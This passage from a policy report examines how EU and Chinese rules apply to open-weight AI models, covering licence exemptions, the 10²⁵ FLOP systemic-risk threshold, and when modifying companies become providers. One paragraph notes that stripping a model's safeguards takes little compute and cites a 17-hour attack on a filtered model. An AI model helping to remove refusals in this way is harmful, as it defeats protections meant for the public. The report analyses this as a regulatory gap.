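|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
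| Notification, safety testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The reasoning is that a developer who publishes the weights and describes the model's architecture and use has already disclosed much of what the documentation would contain. The weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright policy and the summary are still required.

The relief also depends on the licence, which must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences with restrictions that begin at a certain number of users. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review for very large hosts, so it might not qualify. GLM-5.3 Flash should qualify because it has a plain MIT licence.

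The relief ends when a model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Llama 3.1 405B is well above this threshold. Its provider would have to test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks the tests reveal. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will pass it, which can be before training ends. The Act's preamble says early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to secure after release. If reports are right, the United States drew the opposite conclusion in its August framework.

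Training compute is a crude measure of danger. By the formula above, Beam could train on about 72 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model newer and stronger than Llama 3.1 405B may fall below the threshold that Llama passed in 2024. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model has none.

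Some of the systemic-risk duties are poorly suited to open-weight models. A provider can test a model before release as well as a closed developer can, but it will learn of few incidents that occur when others run the model on private servers. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which describes one way to comply, covers the security of weights only until a company publishes or securely deletes them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model, but if it ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi, copies that people had already downloaded would remain on their computers. The duties that apply before release are therefore the most likely to protect people.

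### When a modified model gets a new provider

A company that changes somebody else's model can become its provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest this happens when the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴.

| Added training | Share of original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁴ | 17% | The company does not become a provider |
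| 3 × 10²⁴ | 50% | The company becomes the provider of the modified model |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 83% | The company becomes the provider, and the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

The new provider's duties cover only its changes, such as the data it added. In the last case, however, the two companies' combined training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the Act counts cumulative compute, the modified model would apparently be presumed to have systemic risk, even though neither company passed the threshold alone.

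Modifiers often don't know how much computing power the original model took to train. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed limit of a third of 10²³ floating-point operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

Cursor would be well above a third, since its own figures for Composer 2.5 suggest it added almost six times the original amount. If it offers Composer 2.5 in Europe, it would be the provider under the guidelines, and it would get none of the relief for open-source models because it doesn't publish the weights. The test in the American defence bill is instead whether a model descends from a Chinese one, and extra training by an American company may not change the result.

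The rule sensibly spares a bank that fine-tunes a model on its own documents. But it misses the modifications that matter most for misuse, because removing safeguards takes little computing power. The 17-hour attack on a filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, assuming each of the two processors performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The model's original training took about 2.3 × 10²² operations by the formula above, and a third of that is more than 150 times what the attack used.

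The Commission treats the one-third figure as an indication. In principle, the test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing its refusals could do that. But someone who uploads such a version anonymously is unlikely to notify the Commission, so hosting platforms and the police will usually be better placed to act.

### China: recommendations for weights, rules for services

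TC260, the Chinese committee that drafts national cybersecurity standards, recommends that developers of open models work more closely with open-source communities, according to Tse and colleagues. It says they should jointly strengthen the rules for disclosing risks, state clearly which uses are prohibited, and clarify who has which security obligations. Z.ai's register of software flaws and its licence for GLM-5.3 partly meet these recommendations.

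TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, is non-binding guidance and carries no penalties. China also has mandatory national standards (GB) and recommended ones (GB/T). A recommended standard can matter in practice if officials use it to decide whether to approve a service, but a developer that only publishes weights doesn't seem to need that approval.

The binding rules apply once a company offers a model to the Chinese public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. Z.ai therefore has to comply for its chat service in China, but a German company that downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it for its own staff does not.

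China's labelling rules have the same limit. Since September 2025, a mandatory standard has required services to label AI-generated text, images and other material. The rule works on Chinese platforms, but anyone running a private copy of a Chinese model can leave the label out.

No public Chinese rule appears to have required Z.ai to delay GLM-5.3 for two weeks or to show anyone its test results before publishing the weights. But Chinese officials can influence a company privately, and outsiders would probably not find out.
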